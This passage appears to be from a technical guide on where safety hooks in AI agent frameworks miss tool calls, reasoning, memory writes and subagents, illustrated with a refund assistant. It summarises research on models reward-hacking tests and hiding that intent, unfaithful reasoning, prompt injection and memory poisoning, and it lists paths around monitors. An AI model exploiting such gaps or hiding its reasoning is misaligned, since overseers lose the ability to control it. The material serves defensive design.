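
Even when a framework emits an event for a tool, a hook can miss the call because its matcher names a different tool. For example, a developer on a Mac might write a `Bash` hook that blocks destructive commands and share it with colleagues on Windows. Where Claude Code's PowerShell tool is enabled on Windows, the model treats PowerShell as its main shell. If the computer does not have Git Bash, Claude Code does not offer the Bash tool, and the hook never runs. Anthropic recommends the matcher `Bash|PowerShell`. The script also has to recognise PowerShell's commands, since a search for `rm -rf` will not find `Remove-Item -Recurse`.

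Path separators cause a similar problem on Windows, where Claude Code passes file paths to hooks with backslashes. A script that looks for `/src/` will run, find no match and let the call proceed. Converting the backslashes to forward slashes before comparing fixes this.

Names also change when a developer repackages a tool. If an MCP server called `db` provides a `query` tool, a hook can match it as `mcp__db__query`. If a plugin called `my-plugin` includes the same server, the tool's name becomes `mcp__plugin_my-plugin_db__query`, and the old matcher silently stops matching it.

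A new tool can also do something that an existing tool already does. Claude Code's `Monitor` tool can start shell commands, and since version 2.1.314 a `PreToolUse` hook that matches `Bash` also runs for those commands. That hook can block them, but it can approve or rewrite them only if its matcher includes `Monitor`. A `PostToolUse` hook that matches `Bash` still doesn't run for them, so a log built on that hook would omit them.

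Google's documentation contains what looks like the same kind of mistake. One example shows a hook that keeps an agent away from a file of employees' salaries. The Python and JavaScript versions match `view_file`, the tool's name in Google's list. The Java and Go versions match `read_file`, which is not in the list. If the list is correct, a developer who copied either of those versions would have a privacy check that never ran. Google also warns that the pattern `.*_file` appears to cover every file tool but misses `replace_file_content`, which edits existing files.

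All these mistakes let the call through, which is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. To reverse this, a developer can leave out the matcher, so that the hook runs for every call that triggers the event, and have the script refuse any tool name it does not recognise. New or renamed tools would then not work until someone added them to the script. This would also add some delay to every call and annoy a few users, which seems acceptable for an agent that can spend money.

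### The refund assistant's lookup, search and payment

If the shop builds its assistant on the Agents SDK, its safety layer receives the order lookup (action 1) and the refund (action 6), which are both function tools.

The tool hook receives nothing for the web search about a recall (action 2). If the model includes the customer's name and order number in the query, the provider has already run the search by the time the shop's code receives the response. The shop has then broken its rule that order details may go only to the customer, and its safety layer has no record of the breach. The shop could replace the hosted search with a function tool that calls a search service from its own code. A guardrail could then check each query and block any that contained order details. This would take some extra work, and the agent would need another model call after each search to read the results.

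Refunds could also bypass the guardrail after a change that seems harmless. Suppose the payment company launches an MCP server, and the shop connects it as a hosted tool to avoid maintaining its own refund function. OpenAI's API would then send refunds straight to the payment company. The guardrail on the old function would remain in the shop's code but never run. If the shop kept the default approvals, it could apply its 100-dollar rule in the code that answers approval requests. If it had set approvals to `never`, it would find out about a large refund only afterwards.

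The same three actions give different results on other products. If the lookup and refund were MCP tools, a correctly named hook in Claude Code would receive all three. Codex, as documented in May, would miss the search, and Google's hooks would miss all three.

### Hooks beside permissions and sandboxes

Vendors generally present hooks as one layer of protection among several. Anthropic tells developers to use permission rules for a firm refusal, because the `if` filter that narrows a hook to certain commands is only best-effort. Google calls its hooks guidance and operational guardrails, partly because an agent that can write files in the sandbox may be able to change the hooks themselves. To protect against tampering, Google advises companies to load the configuration from a read-only repository. For authorized cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends separate limits on files, networks and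 identities, and refusing an action if its review times out.

This is a reasonable position if another layer covers the path that the hook misses and can apply the same rule. Anthropic's deny rule for `Read` does both, since it blocks a protected file whether the model opens it or a user mentions it. A sandbox that made serpro69's forbidden files unreadable would also work, whichever tool Codex used.

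The argument is weaker for rules that depend on what an action means. A network rule can allow or block connections to the payment company, but it can't distinguish an 80-dollar refund from a 140-dollar one, because both go to the same address. To back up its 100-dollar rule, the shop would need a limit in the payment service.

Hosted tools are the hardest to contain with a sandbox, because a sandbox on the shop's computers confines only the programs that run there. A hosted search or MCP call starts on OpenAI's servers. The only related traffic that leaves the shop is the request to the model, which the shop's network rules must allow or the assistant won't work. Neither the hook nor the sandbox covers the hosted call, so the shop must rely on the provider's controls, such as approvals and the list of allowed tools, or do without the hosted tool.

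## Reasoning steps that hooks cannot see

Before a model proposes a tool call, it often writes out some reasoning. In the refund case, it might compare the customer's complaint with the order record and work out how much to pay back. A monitor with access to this text could learn why the agent proposed a 140-dollar refund. That access depends on what the model provider returns and what the framework does with it.

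Hooks around a model call, such as LangChain's `wrap_model_call` and the lifecycle events in OpenAI's Agents SDK, receive the request and the response. They run outside the model, so they get only as much of the reasoning as the provider sends back.

### Written and unwritten reasoning

The phrase "internal reasoning" can refer to three different things:

- **Reasoning before an answer** is text that the model writes before its reply or its first tool call. The model produces it token by token, like the rest of its output, and the provider separates it from the reply. Providers call it thinking or chain of thought.
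- **Reasoning between tool calls** is text that the model writes after it receives one tool's result and before it calls the next tool. With a hosted tool, this can happen inside a single model call, before the framework receives anything.
- **Unwritten computation** is the arithmetic inside the neural network that produces each token. It never becomes text.

Function tools give a hook better timing because the model call ends when the model proposes using a tool. Any reasoning about the tool's result comes in the next response, which a blocking hook can check before the next tool runs.

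No framework hook receives the computation a model does without writing it out, even if the provider returns every word the model wrote. A company that runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) could record the network's internal values, but it would have to do so in the software that runs the model.

Sometimes a model acts without writing any reasoning. Anthropic's *Thinking* says that current Claude models, in their default mode, can skip reasoning on simple requests. Some Claude models also let a developer force a tool call, and the response then starts with the call and contains no reasoning. Google Cloud's *Thinking* warns that Gemini may answer without thinking even when a developer has asked for its thoughts. A monitor therefore can't infer from missing reasoning whether something has gone wrong.

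### What providers return

Suppose the shop runs its assistant on Claude Fable 5.2 with the default settings. A response that proposes the refund would look roughly like this:

```json
{
  "content": [
    {
      "type": "thinking",
      "thinking": "",
      "signature": "EqMBCkYICxIM..."
    },
    {
      "type": "tool_use",
      "id": "toolu_01...",
      "name": "refund",
      "input": { "order": "K-2041", "amount": 140 }
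    }
  ]
}
```

A monitor can read the tool's name, the order number and the amount, but the `thinking` field is empty. The `signature` field contains the full reasoning in an encrypted form that the shop cannot read. The shop's software has to send the block containing both fields back unchanged with the tool's result so that the model can continue its reasoning.

If the shop sets the `display` option to `summarized`, the `thinking` field contains a summary written by a different model. No setting returns the original text, and Anthropic says this policy prevents misuse. Asking the model to put its reasoning in the answer instead might lead to a refusal, which the API labels `reasoning_extraction`.

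Several recent Claude models write short progress updates between tool calls for the person watching the agent. With `summarized`, these updates arrive in the same kind of block as the reasoning summaries, so a monitor cannot distinguish the two. Anthropic also returns `redacted_thinking` blocks, which contain no readable text, when it withholds part of the reasoning for safety. Code that selects only `thinking` blocks will drop these, so a monitor may have no record that anything was withheld.

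Newer Claude models return less of their reasoning by default. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning and the Claude 4 models returned a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. Summaries remained the default through Claude Opus 4.6, but from Opus 4.7 the default was an empty field. A safety layer that relied on the default and searched the summaries for warning signs would have kept running after an upgrade from Opus 4.6 to 4.7, but on empty text and without any error. Setting `display` explicitly avoids this, and an alert for a long run of empty blocks would catch similar changes.

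OpenAI does not return raw reasoning either. A developer can request a summary, although the developer's organization may first have to be verified to get one for the latest models. In OpenAI's sample response to a question about the capital of France, the summary includes the idea of perhaps adding a hint of the city's charm, but the answer is just "The capital of France is Paris." Summaries can include ideas that the model does not act on, so a monitor that treats every idea in them as a plan will raise false alarms.

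By default, Google returns only the final output. Developers can turn on summaries of the model's reasoning, but Google's *Gemini thinking* says a summary may still be empty, for example when the model did little reasoning. Every thought step has an encrypted signature, whether or not it has a summary.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, returns the reasoning itself. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* shows an agent answering a question about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou. After the agent looks up the date, the model returns "Today is 2026-04-19, so tomorrow is 2026-04-20." in the `reasoning_content` field. The field also contains the model's plan to call the weather function. The response's `content` field is empty, so a monitor that reads only `content` would have no text to explain the call.

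| Provider and date of documentation | Readable reasoning by default | Readable reasoning on request | Form in which reasoning goes back to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 and later models (November 2026) | None | Summary | Encrypted |
| OpenAI (November 2026) | None | Summary | Encrypted, or stored by OpenAI |
| Google, Gemini models up to 3.5 (June 2026) | None | Summary, which may be empty | Encrypted, or stored by Google |
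| DeepSeek V4 (August 2026) | Full text | Full text | Plain text |

All three providers that hide the reasoning still charge for it, and developers can get some indication of how much there was. OpenAI and Google report the number of reasoning tokens. In an example from LangChain's *Messages*, a model that receives "Hello!" produces 304 output tokens, of which 256 are reasoning. A monitor could flag a routine refund that took 20,000 reasoning tokens, but developers could not tell from the number what was unusual about the refund.

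### What frameworks pass on

LangChain converts each provider's format into a standard `reasoning` block, so a hook can read summaries from Anthropic and OpenAI in the same way. But according to a comment in LangChain's source code, the block can contain either a summary or the raw reasoning, and a monitor that reads only this field cannot tell which. Because a summary may leave out important sentences, the safety layer should record which provider and settings produced the text.

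A framework can also discard reasoning that a provider did return. Many companies offer models through an interface that copies OpenAI's, so developers often connect to them with software written for OpenAI. LangChain's *ChatOpenAI* warns that this Python component does not keep non-standard fields such as `reasoning_content`. If a developer uses it to connect to DeepSeek, the provider sends the full reasoning, but LangChain drops it before any hook runs. LangChain recommends using its separate DeepSeek component instead. Its JavaScript package has since been fixed to preserve the field, so whether the reasoning is kept can depend on the programming language and the version.

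Coding agents give hooks less of the model's output. Claude Code, for example, has no hook for individual model calls, and its `PreToolUse` hook receives data describing the proposed tool call but not the thinking block that came before it. Anyone assessing a safety layer can check what a hook misses with a single request, by saving both the provider's original response and the data the hook received, then comparing them.

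A safety layer can also disrupt reasoning that it cannot read. Suppose the shop's hook removes a card number from an old tool result several steps after the model first received it. On the latest Claude models, changing an earlier message invalidates the thinking blocks that follow it, and Anthropic's API may reject the next request. On GPT-6.2 and later models, OpenAI removes the affected reasoning from the model's context and can report this in the `input_transformations` field. The shop can avoid both problems by removing the card number before the model first receives the result.

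### What a monitor loses without the reasoning

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) measures how much access to an agent's reasoning helps a monitor detect misbehavior. The agent was an OpenAI reasoning model that, during training on coding tasks, had learned to pass tests without doing the work, for instance by making a program exit before the tests ran. GPT-4o, acting as the monitor, caught 60% of the cheating when it received only the agent's actions and outputs, and 95% when it also received the reasoning.

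The difference is large, but a company that builds on a provider's API should not expect the same benefit. The researchers worked at OpenAI and gave their monitor the raw reasoning, whereas OpenAI's customers get a summary at most. The result also concerns cheating on programming tests, where the model often wrote openly about what it was doing. A customer service agent that follows a planted instruction may not write about it so openly.

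Even ordinary text from the model can help a monitor interpret an action. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a "semantic gap" between what an agent is trying to do and what it does to the computer. Framework monitoring records the model's text and its choice of tool, but can miss what a shell command does next. Operating system monitoring records the command's effects but not the reason for them, so a harmless script and a malicious one can both appear as a process writing to a file.

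AgentSight combines both records. In one test, a developer's agent was asked to build a program whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt, and the agent then sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and a second model concluded that the agent's actions did not fit its stated goal. The combined record was enough to detect this attack, but Zheng and colleagues did not repeat the test without the text from the agent's model, so the test does not show how much that text contributed. AgentSight reads the text from traffic between the agent and the provider, so it cannot recover reasoning that the provider encrypts or leaves out.

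### Whether written reasoning is accurate

A model's written reasoning may leave out what actually led to its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, probably because of the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 model 39%.

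This is strong evidence against using reasoning to clear an agent of suspicion. Even if a monitor finds nothing troubling in the text, the model may have acted on something it didn't write down. Training can make the problem worse. When Baker and colleagues penalized their model for reasoning that revealed cheating, it learned to hide its intent and kept cheating. A company that buys access to a model usually can't check whether the provider has trained it this way.

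But a monitor can detect a problem from an incomplete explanation if it contains some evidence that the action alone would not provide, and Baker and colleagues' monitor clearly got some. The hints in the first study were also easy to use, since a model can adopt a professor's answer without working anything out. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, ran a similar experiment with harder hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When the models had to reason in writing to use a hint, they almost always revealed that they were using it.

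Written reasoning is therefore probably most useful for long or difficult tasks, where the model has to work through several steps. An agent can approve a refund or send an e-mail without much thought, so a monitor may learn little from its reasoning even when a mistake would be serious. These results may not apply to summaries written by another model, because the experiments tested the models' own reasoning.

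### Whether complete mediation covers reasoning

Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. Reasoning by itself does not open a file or pay a customer. If the model reasons about a customer's address, it must have received the address earlier, for example through an order lookup, and the rule requires a check on that earlier access. A safety layer can therefore follow the rule without reading any reasoning.

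David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026) develop this position formally in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, for agents that test a client's systems for security weaknesses. They write that "the model's internal intent is not the right enforcement object". Their monitor checks network requests, file operations and new processes against a contract. The contract specifies which targets are in scope, which effects are allowed or forbidden, how much of a resource the agent may use and where it may send its findings.

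In an example from David and colleagues, a client allows tests only on its own web addresses. One of the client's pages contains a hidden instruction to send the findings to an outside address. If the agent tries to obey, the monitor refuses the request because the address is out of scope. The refusal does not depend on whether the model was deceived, careless or hostile. David and colleagues prove that the permitted actions will always satisfy the contract, whatever the model does, and the proof assistant Lean checked the core of the proof.

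The proof assumes that every effect reaches the monitor before it happens. A safety layer built on hooks often does not meet this condition, and access to the model's reasoning would not fix that. For example, the monitor might read the model's plan to run a hosted search only after the search had finished.

The proof also doesn't cover harm in the content of a permitted action. In the security example, an allowed web request could carry an attack in its text. David and colleagues suggest checking the meaning of such content, but do not claim that this is reliable. The model's reasoning can provide additional evidence. The shop can enforce its 100-dollar rule using only the amount in the tool call, but the call doesn't contain enough information to check whether goods really arrived broken. A summary of the model's reasoning might show that it noticed a contradiction in the customer's story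 and approved an 80-dollar refund anyway, and the shop could then hold the payment for an employee to review.

The shop should use the reasoning only to add such holds, never to remove one. A planted instruction that changes the model's actions can also change what the model writes, so a persuasive explanation should not exempt a 140-dollar refund from the rule.

Complete mediation applies once software stores the reasoning or sends it somewhere, because each of those actions is an effect that needs a check. If the shop's log saves a summary that includes the customer's address, it creates another copy of personal data. If the agent copies a conclusion from its reasoning into long-term memory, that conclusion can influence later conversations.

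## Memory writes and other changes to stored context

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Anything an agent appears to remember is text that some software stored earlier and put back into the prompt. Most agents draw on several kinds of stored context:

- The message history contains the conversation and the tool results so far.
- A summary replaces older messages when the conversation gets close to the model's limit.
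- Memory files contain notes that the agent can read and edit in later conversations.
- A store is a database of separate records. A key-value store finds a record by its name, and a vector store finds records whose meaning is similar to a question.
- Instruction files, such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md` in a software project, contain standing rules that the framework loads when the agent starts.

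*Agent Memory* (2026) sorts memory systems by how they turn a conversation into records. Some leave the history in the prompt and create no records. Others split the text by fixed rules, have a model extract facts at set points, or let the agent decide when to write. Many systems later merge, compress or delete records, so a record can change long after the conversation that produced it. Whether a hook runs depends mostly on which code makes the change.

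### Writes made through a tool

Deep Agents is LangChain's package for agents that work on long tasks. According to LangChain's *Memory*, these agents by default use a tool called `edit_file` to update their memory files during the conversation. The model proposes each edit as a tool call, so a `wrap_tool_call` hook can read the new text and block the edit. The edit also appears in the trace, which is the record of the run's events.

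Developers can instead write permission rules that allow or deny access to certain paths. According to LangChain, these rules apply only to the built-in file tools, not to custom tools, MCP tools or shell commands in a sandbox, and an operation goes ahead if no rule matches it. For custom tools, LangChain recommends policy hooks on the backend, the component that stores the files.

A tool's own code can also write to memory. LangGraph, which runs LangChain's agents, gives tools access to a store through LangChain's `runtime.store` parameter. Suppose the shop's order lookup also saves the customer's latest address there. A hook around the tool would receive the order number and the result, but not the write, so it would log an ordinary lookup. The shop could move the write into a separate tool or put a check in the function that saves the address.

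### Writes made by the framework

LangGraph saves each conversation as it runs, without a tool call. Deep Agents also moves large tool results into `/large_tool_results/` and old messages into `/conversation_history/`. The model doesn't propose these writes, so a tool hook has no separate call to approve or refuse.

The backend determines where the text is stored. LangChain warns that the local disk backend, used alone, writes these internal files to disk among the project's own files. A long order record could therefore leave a customer's address on disk even though the agent never asked to save it. LangChain recommends a combined backend that sends only chosen folders to disk and keeps the internal files in temporary storage.

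Another backend stores files in LangChain's online Hub. According to LangChain's *deepagents*, the backend briefly queues changes, combines them and has a single worker upload them. A hook can still refuse an edit before it is queued, but a log entry made when the tool returns could record a write that has not yet reached the Hub or that later fails.

Framework code also loads memory. The memory middleware in Deep Agents reads `AGENTS.md` and adds its text to the system prompt without a tool call. A hook around the model call can check this text if it is placed between the memory middleware and the model. Rao (2026) builds an agent this way in *The Middleware Gap in AI Agent Frameworks*, putting his own component last in the middleware list.

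### Memory services and background jobs

In Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), an agent framework, a hook can start the memory write. Google Cloud's *Memory Bank quickstart with ADK* has developers call `add_session_to_memory` from a callback. This sends all the events in the session to Memory Bank, a Google Cloud service that generates memories from them. The callback could hold back a session that contains sensitive data, but it cannot check the memories, because the service has not written them yet.

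Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Memory Bank quickstart with Agent Development Kit* describes two ways to retrieve memories. `LoadMemoryTool` is an ordinary tool that the model calls when it needs a memory. `PreloadMemoryTool` retrieves memories at the start of every turn and puts them in the system instruction, without the model calling it.

Mem0, which sells a memory service for agents, also connects to ADK. Its sample callback saves the session after each turn. If saving fails, Mem0's code ignores one type of error and prints any other, and the agent keeps running. This is reasonable for ordinary notes, but a customer's request not to receive e-mail could be lost without anyone noticing. Mem0 also shares memory across a hierarchy of agents, so a note from one agent can reach another whose hooks never received the original conversation.

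Some writes happen after the run has ended. LangChain describes a second agent, called a consolidation agent, that reviews recent conversations and merges important facts into a user's memory file. In its example, this agent runs every six hours and searches up to 20 conversations from the previous six hours. Middleware on the main agent does not apply to the consolidation agent, and the example registers no middleware on the latter. A developer who wants to check these writes has to add the safety middleware to the consolidation agent too.

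Application code can also write to the store directly, without running any agent hook. LangChain recommends writing company policies this way, with rules that stop the agent from changing them. The missing hook does little harm here because the company's own software controls the content and ordinary access controls can protect it.

| Stored context | What writes it | Hook that can check the write |
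|---|---|---|
| LangGraph message history | The framework | None for the save itself; hooks on model and tool calls can check the text first |
| Deep Agents memory file | The agent, with `edit_file` | Tool hook |
| LangGraph store | A tool's code or the application | Tool hook for the call, but not for the write inside it; none for the application |
| Large tool results and old messages in Deep Agents | The framework | No tool hook for the separate write |
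| Memory Bank | Google Cloud's service | The callback that sends the session, before any memories exist |
| Consolidated memory file | A second agent on a schedule | Only hooks registered on that agent |

### Instructions, files and summaries in Claude Code

Claude Code has hook events for several changes to stored context, but only one of those events can block anything. People write instructions in `CLAUDE.md` files, and the model writes its own notes, called "auto memory", which include the user's preferences and corrections. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the auto memory index, `MEMORY.md`, at the start of every conversation. The model opens the other auto memory notes with its file tools, which trigger `PreToolUse`.

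The `InstructionsLoaded` event records that Claude Code has loaded a `CLAUDE.md` or rules file, and why. The hook runs in the background, and Anthropic says Claude Code discards its output, so the hook cannot keep the file out of the model's context. A company can keep the file out by listing it in the `claudeMdExcludes` setting.

The `InstructionsLoaded` event also misses some files. If a project has an `AGENTS.md` file and no `CLAUDE.md`, Claude Code reads `AGENTS.md` directly from version 2.1.277 onward, and the event does not fire. A team could download a project whose instructions load into every session and find no record of them in the log. Adding a `CLAUDE.md` that imports `AGENTS.md` fixes this, because the event does fire for imported files. Anthropic's description of the event does not mention `MEMORY.md`.

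The `FileChanged` hook runs after a file changes on disk, but only for files on its watch list. Claude Code looks in the working directory for the files named in the hook's matcher, but auto memory is normally in the user's home directory. A company can watch the memory files by having a `SessionStart` hook supply their full paths. A matcher of `*` makes Claude Code watch for a file literally named `*`, not for every file.

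Checking after the fact is more useful for a memory file than for a payment, since a bad note has no effect until a model reads it. A `FileChanged` hook could move a changed note aside for review before the next session. The current session would still be at risk, because the model that wrote the note already has its contents in context.

A `PreCompact` hook can block compaction, but it runs before the summary exists. A `PostCompact` hook receives the summary but cannot change it. If `PreCompact` blocks compaction that Claude Code started early, the conversation continues at full length, but if the API has already rejected a request as too long, that request fails.

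A company can also influence the summary through a `PreCompact` hook. If the hook succeeds, Claude Code treats its output as instructions for writing the summary, so the company could use it to tell the model to keep the refund limit and label customers' claims. The model may not follow these instructions. Anthropic recommends putting rules that must survive compaction in the project's main `CLAUDE.md`, which Claude Code rereads from disk afterward. A `SessionStart` hook also runs after compaction and can add text. A limit that a `PreToolUse` script enforces does not depend on the summary.

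### Why a missed write matters later

An agent can retrieve text from a memory store months later, in a conversation with someone else. According to *The Price of Safety* (2026), retrieval ranks memories by similarity without checking whether their source is trustworthy. A customer's claim about the refund policy can therefore rank as highly as the policy itself. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes how untrusted text that enters memory turns an attack on one run into a lasting problem of tracing where information came from.

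Summaries make stored claims harder to trace. Prompt injection filters look for suspicious wording in incoming text, but *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a summary can remove that wording. The claim may remain. Claude Code's auto memory notes can record a type and the time of the last write, neither of which identifies a source. Claude Code also deletes transcripts after a set period but keeps the notes, so an investigator may find a strange note with no conversation to trace it to.

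Checking content when an agent writes it to memory helps only partly. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that existing prompt injection defenses fail on entries that look like valid facts, policies or past experiences and contain no command. It recommends narrow rules about what an agent may store, a record of each entry's origin, and filters that separate trusted from untrusted text during compaction. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) tested whether a memory system's screening engaged at all when someone tried to write poisoned entries, and its main result was negative. A company that adds a hook for memory writes would still need a better test than whether the text looks harmless.

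A record of origin can also fail if rewriting changes it. *Ground Truth First* (2026) reports a proof by Louck (2026) that defenses based on an entry's content or history are unsound if text can become attributed to a more trusted source. This can happen when the agent summarises the text or a trusted tool repeats it. Louck's remedy permanently ties an entry's authority to its original source.

### Ten hooks that track where text came from

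*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) develops a defense along these lines for personal agents that run continuously on their owner's computer. Every piece of text carries tags that identify the channel, person and device it came from. The owner decides which combinations of person and device to trust. Before an important action, the software that runs the agent checks the tags of everything that may have influenced the action.

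When the agent produces new text from older pieces $b_1$ to $b_n$, the new text inherits all their tags:

$$\Pi(f(b_1,\ldots,b_n)) = \bigcup_i \big(\tau(b_i) \cup \Pi(b_i)\big)$$

Here $\tau(b)$ is the set of tags that piece $b$ received when it arrived, and $\Pi(b)$ is the set it has accumulated since. A summary of a message from the owner and a message from a stranger carries both tags, and summarising it again cannot remove the stranger's tag.

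Five hooks maintain the tags and five make decisions:

| Hook | When it runs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | Input arrives from outside | Records the authenticated source |
| H2 | The agent writes to memory | Gives the entry the tags of everything that contributed to it |
| H3 | The agent retrieves a memory | Counts the memory as an influence on the next action |
| H4 | The agent creates or changes a skill, plugin or MCP server | Passes on the tags |
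| H5 | The agent loads a skill, plugin or MCP server | Registers its description and contents |
| H6 | The model proposes a tool call | Decides on actions such as running a skill, calling an MCP tool or reading contacts |
| H7 | The agent is about to run a shell command | Decides |
| H8 | The agent is about to write a file outside its temporary area or change its own configuration | Decides |
| H9 | The agent is about to create, change or remove a scheduled job | Decides |
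| H10 | The agent is about to send a message or contact the network | Decides |

The deciding hooks let an action proceed only if it meets three conditions:

1. The action is of a kind that appears on a fixed list.
2. The software can identify the source of everything that influenced the action.
3. Every source is trusted, or the owner has approved this exact action.

The second condition covers all text that has been in the model's context since the session began, except text that compaction removed. The summary that replaces the removed text inherits its tags. The proposed tool call also gets tags, so rewording text does not erase the record of its source.

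The fixed list is meant to cover any operation whose effect leaves the agent's process, lasts beyond the session or changes something that another person will later read. The software refuses any unlisted operation that changes stored data or settings, so a new kind of change is blocked until someone adds it to the list. A hook's matcher, by contrast, can miss a tool whose name has changed.

Owners give approvals on a separate device that the model cannot write to. Each approval covers one set of arguments and one destination, works only once and expires. If a retry component tried to pay the same refund twice, the second payment would need its own approval. Permission to load a skill does not cover what the skill does later.

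Maloyan and Namiot considered showing the tags to the model and asking it to refuse suspicious actions, but judged this too weak. They cite experiments in which attackers who adapted to a defense of this kind succeeded at least 90% of the time in twelve settings. Because those experiments concerned jailbreaks, Maloyan and Namiot treat the result as supporting evidence, not proof.

The memory hook, H2, records but never blocks, so a false note can enter memory. The defense relies on a later hook to stop any harmful action based on that note. A memory write seems to belong on the fixed list because it lasts beyond the session, but the paper's detailed list leaves it out. H8 might also apply if the agent stores memories as files.

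Maloyan and Namiot prove that every action the deciding hooks let through has only trusted sources or a valid approval. The proof rests on seven assumptions, one of which is that the ten hooks provide complete mediation. They name several paths that bypass the hooks:

- calls from the agent's program into code written in another language
- storage that the software does not track
- environment variables that the software did not set
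- the saved state of browser plugins

The deciding hooks treat untagged text as untrusted, so text that arrives through one of these paths should lead to a refusal. Actions are harder to contain because no check runs if a skill changes a file or contacts a server without going through a hook. Maloyan and Namiot therefore require a sandbox around the agent.

So far the defense is mainly a specification. A partial implementation covers five of the ten hooks (H1, H2, H3, H6 and H9) for the creation of scheduled jobs, and uses stand-ins for parts of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. The 42 tests cover the decision rules and this implementation. The defense has not been deployed, or tested for how often it would interrupt legitimate work.

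### The refund assistant's note

The shop's safety layer receives nothing when the background job writes its note about the complaint (action 3). Suppose the customer also wrote that an employee had promised full refunds for any future breakage. The customer may have misunderstood, but the job stores the note "The shop has agreed to refund future breakages in full."

Three months later, the customer reports a broken toaster. The assistant retrieves the note and proposes a 90-dollar refund. This is below the 100-dollar limit, so the safety layer allows it. With the ten hooks, the same events would go differently:

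1. H1 tags the original message with the customer's identity.
2. H2 gives the note the same tag, although its text no longer mentions the customer.
3. H3 counts the note as an influence when the assistant retrieves it.
4. H10 holds the refund for an employee when the refund tool tries to contact the payment company.

If the background job wrote directly to the database, H2 would not run and the note would have no tags. H10 would still hold the refund, as long as the assistant retrieved the note through H3.

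However, every conversation starts with a message from a customer, whom the shop cannot trust in this sense, so H10 would hold every refund and every e-mail, with or without the note. The design suits a personal agent with a single owner much better than a public service desk.

Such defenses would make even a personal agent less useful. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026) tested similar ones on six language models with no attacker present. The defenses led to extra confirmations and lost details, and sometimes the agent asked the user even though it had the right detail. When the memory system merged trusted and untrusted entries, it treated the user's own statements as untrusted. Setting entries to expire removed legitimate facts along with planted ones.

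The shop could use a simpler version that limits notes to a few fields, such as the order number, product and type of complaint, and keeps promises of refunds in an order database that the assistant can read but not change. Each note could also carry a source field that the job's code fills in, so that the model cannot alter it. *Ask, Forget, Repair* found that withdrawing a malicious source works only if the agent's own note-taking preserves the record of origin. The shop could then use the source field to find and delete every note from a particular conversation.

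## Subagents and handoffs

In the refund case, the main agent starts a subagent for the correspondence, and the subagent writes and sends the e-mail. Developers divide work this way mostly to save context. LangChain's *Subagents* explains that the main agent receives only a subagent's final result, not the dozens of tool calls that produced it. A safety layer on the main agent may also receive only that result.

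Its coverage depends on how one agent starts another. An assessor can ask four questions about each method:

1. Does a hook receive the start?
2. Can the hook refuse it?
3. Do the hooks also run for the subagent's own actions?
4. Can the safety layer link those actions to the agent that started the subagent?

### Subagents started by a tool call

In Deep Agents, the main agent starts a subagent by calling a tool named `task`:

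1. The model proposes a `task` call with the subagent's name and a description of the work. A `wrap_tool_call` hook on the main agent receives this call and can refuse it.
2. Deep Agents starts the subagent with its own system prompt. By default the subagent is "isolated", meaning that it receives the description but none of the earlier conversation.
3. The subagent runs its own loop of model calls and tool calls. It does not inherit the main agent's custom middleware, so the main agent's hooks do not run for these calls.
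4. The subagent's last message goes back to the main agent as the result of the `task` call.

The hook can block the delegation, but only on the basis of the model's short description. To check the subagent's own calls, a developer has to list the middleware again in the subagent's definition.

An isolated subagent does inherit the main agent's tools, file permissions and approval settings unless its definition replaces them. LangChain says a subagent's approval requests appear in the main agent's run, so the application can handle them in the same place as the main agent's own requests.

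Deep Agents also adds a general-purpose subagent automatically, so an agent may be able to delegate even if its developer never defined a subagent. If an agent doesn't need to delegate, the developer can disable the general-purpose subagent and define no others, and Deep Agents then leaves out the `task` tool.

A newer "fork" mode, still in beta, gives the subagent the main agent's conversation and custom middleware. Whether the safety layer covers a subagent can therefore depend on one word in its definition. If the definition lists a middleware component with the same name as an inherited one, the listed component replaces the inherited one.

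LangChain records the responsible agent's name in each run's metadata, but the name doesn't distinguish between two copies of the same subagent that the main agent starts in parallel. Since version 0.7.33, the metadata also contains the ID of the `task` call that started the subagent, so an investigator can trace an e-mail to the specific delegation that led to it.

In Claude Code, by contrast, hooks from settings files, organization policy and plugins also run inside subagents. According to Anthropic, when a subagent calls a tool, the hook script receives the subagent's ID and type, and an ID for the user prompt that Claude Code is processing. The model starts a subagent by calling the `Agent` tool, and a hook can refuse that call. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* says that permission rules can also deny the `Agent` tool altogether or block particular types of subagent.

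Hooks written into a subagent's own definition are less dependable:

- Claude Code ignores them if the subagent comes from a plugin. Anthropic advises plugin authors to put the hooks in the plugin's general hook file, which applies whenever the plugin is on.
- If the definition belongs to a project, its hooks run only after someone has accepted the trust prompt for that folder. Starting a non-interactive session does not count as acceptance, so an unattended agent could start a subagent without the subagent's own checks.

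Written instructions do not reach every subagent either. The built-in Explore and Plan subagents start without the `CLAUDE.md` files, so a rule that exists only there does not affect them, though a hook in the settings file still applies.

Codex offers less control over the start of a subagent. Its `SubagentStart` hook can add text to the subagent's context. The hook also accepts `continue: false`, but OpenAI says the subagent starts anyway. Because of the limited coverage described earlier, the `PreToolUse` hook as of May 2026 would probably miss a built-in tool that starts a subagent.

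The `SubagentStart` hook receives the subagent's ID and the parent's session ID. The listed fields for `PreToolUse` include the session and the turn but no agent ID, so a log could link a command to the right session without showing which agent proposed it.

### Precompiled graphs

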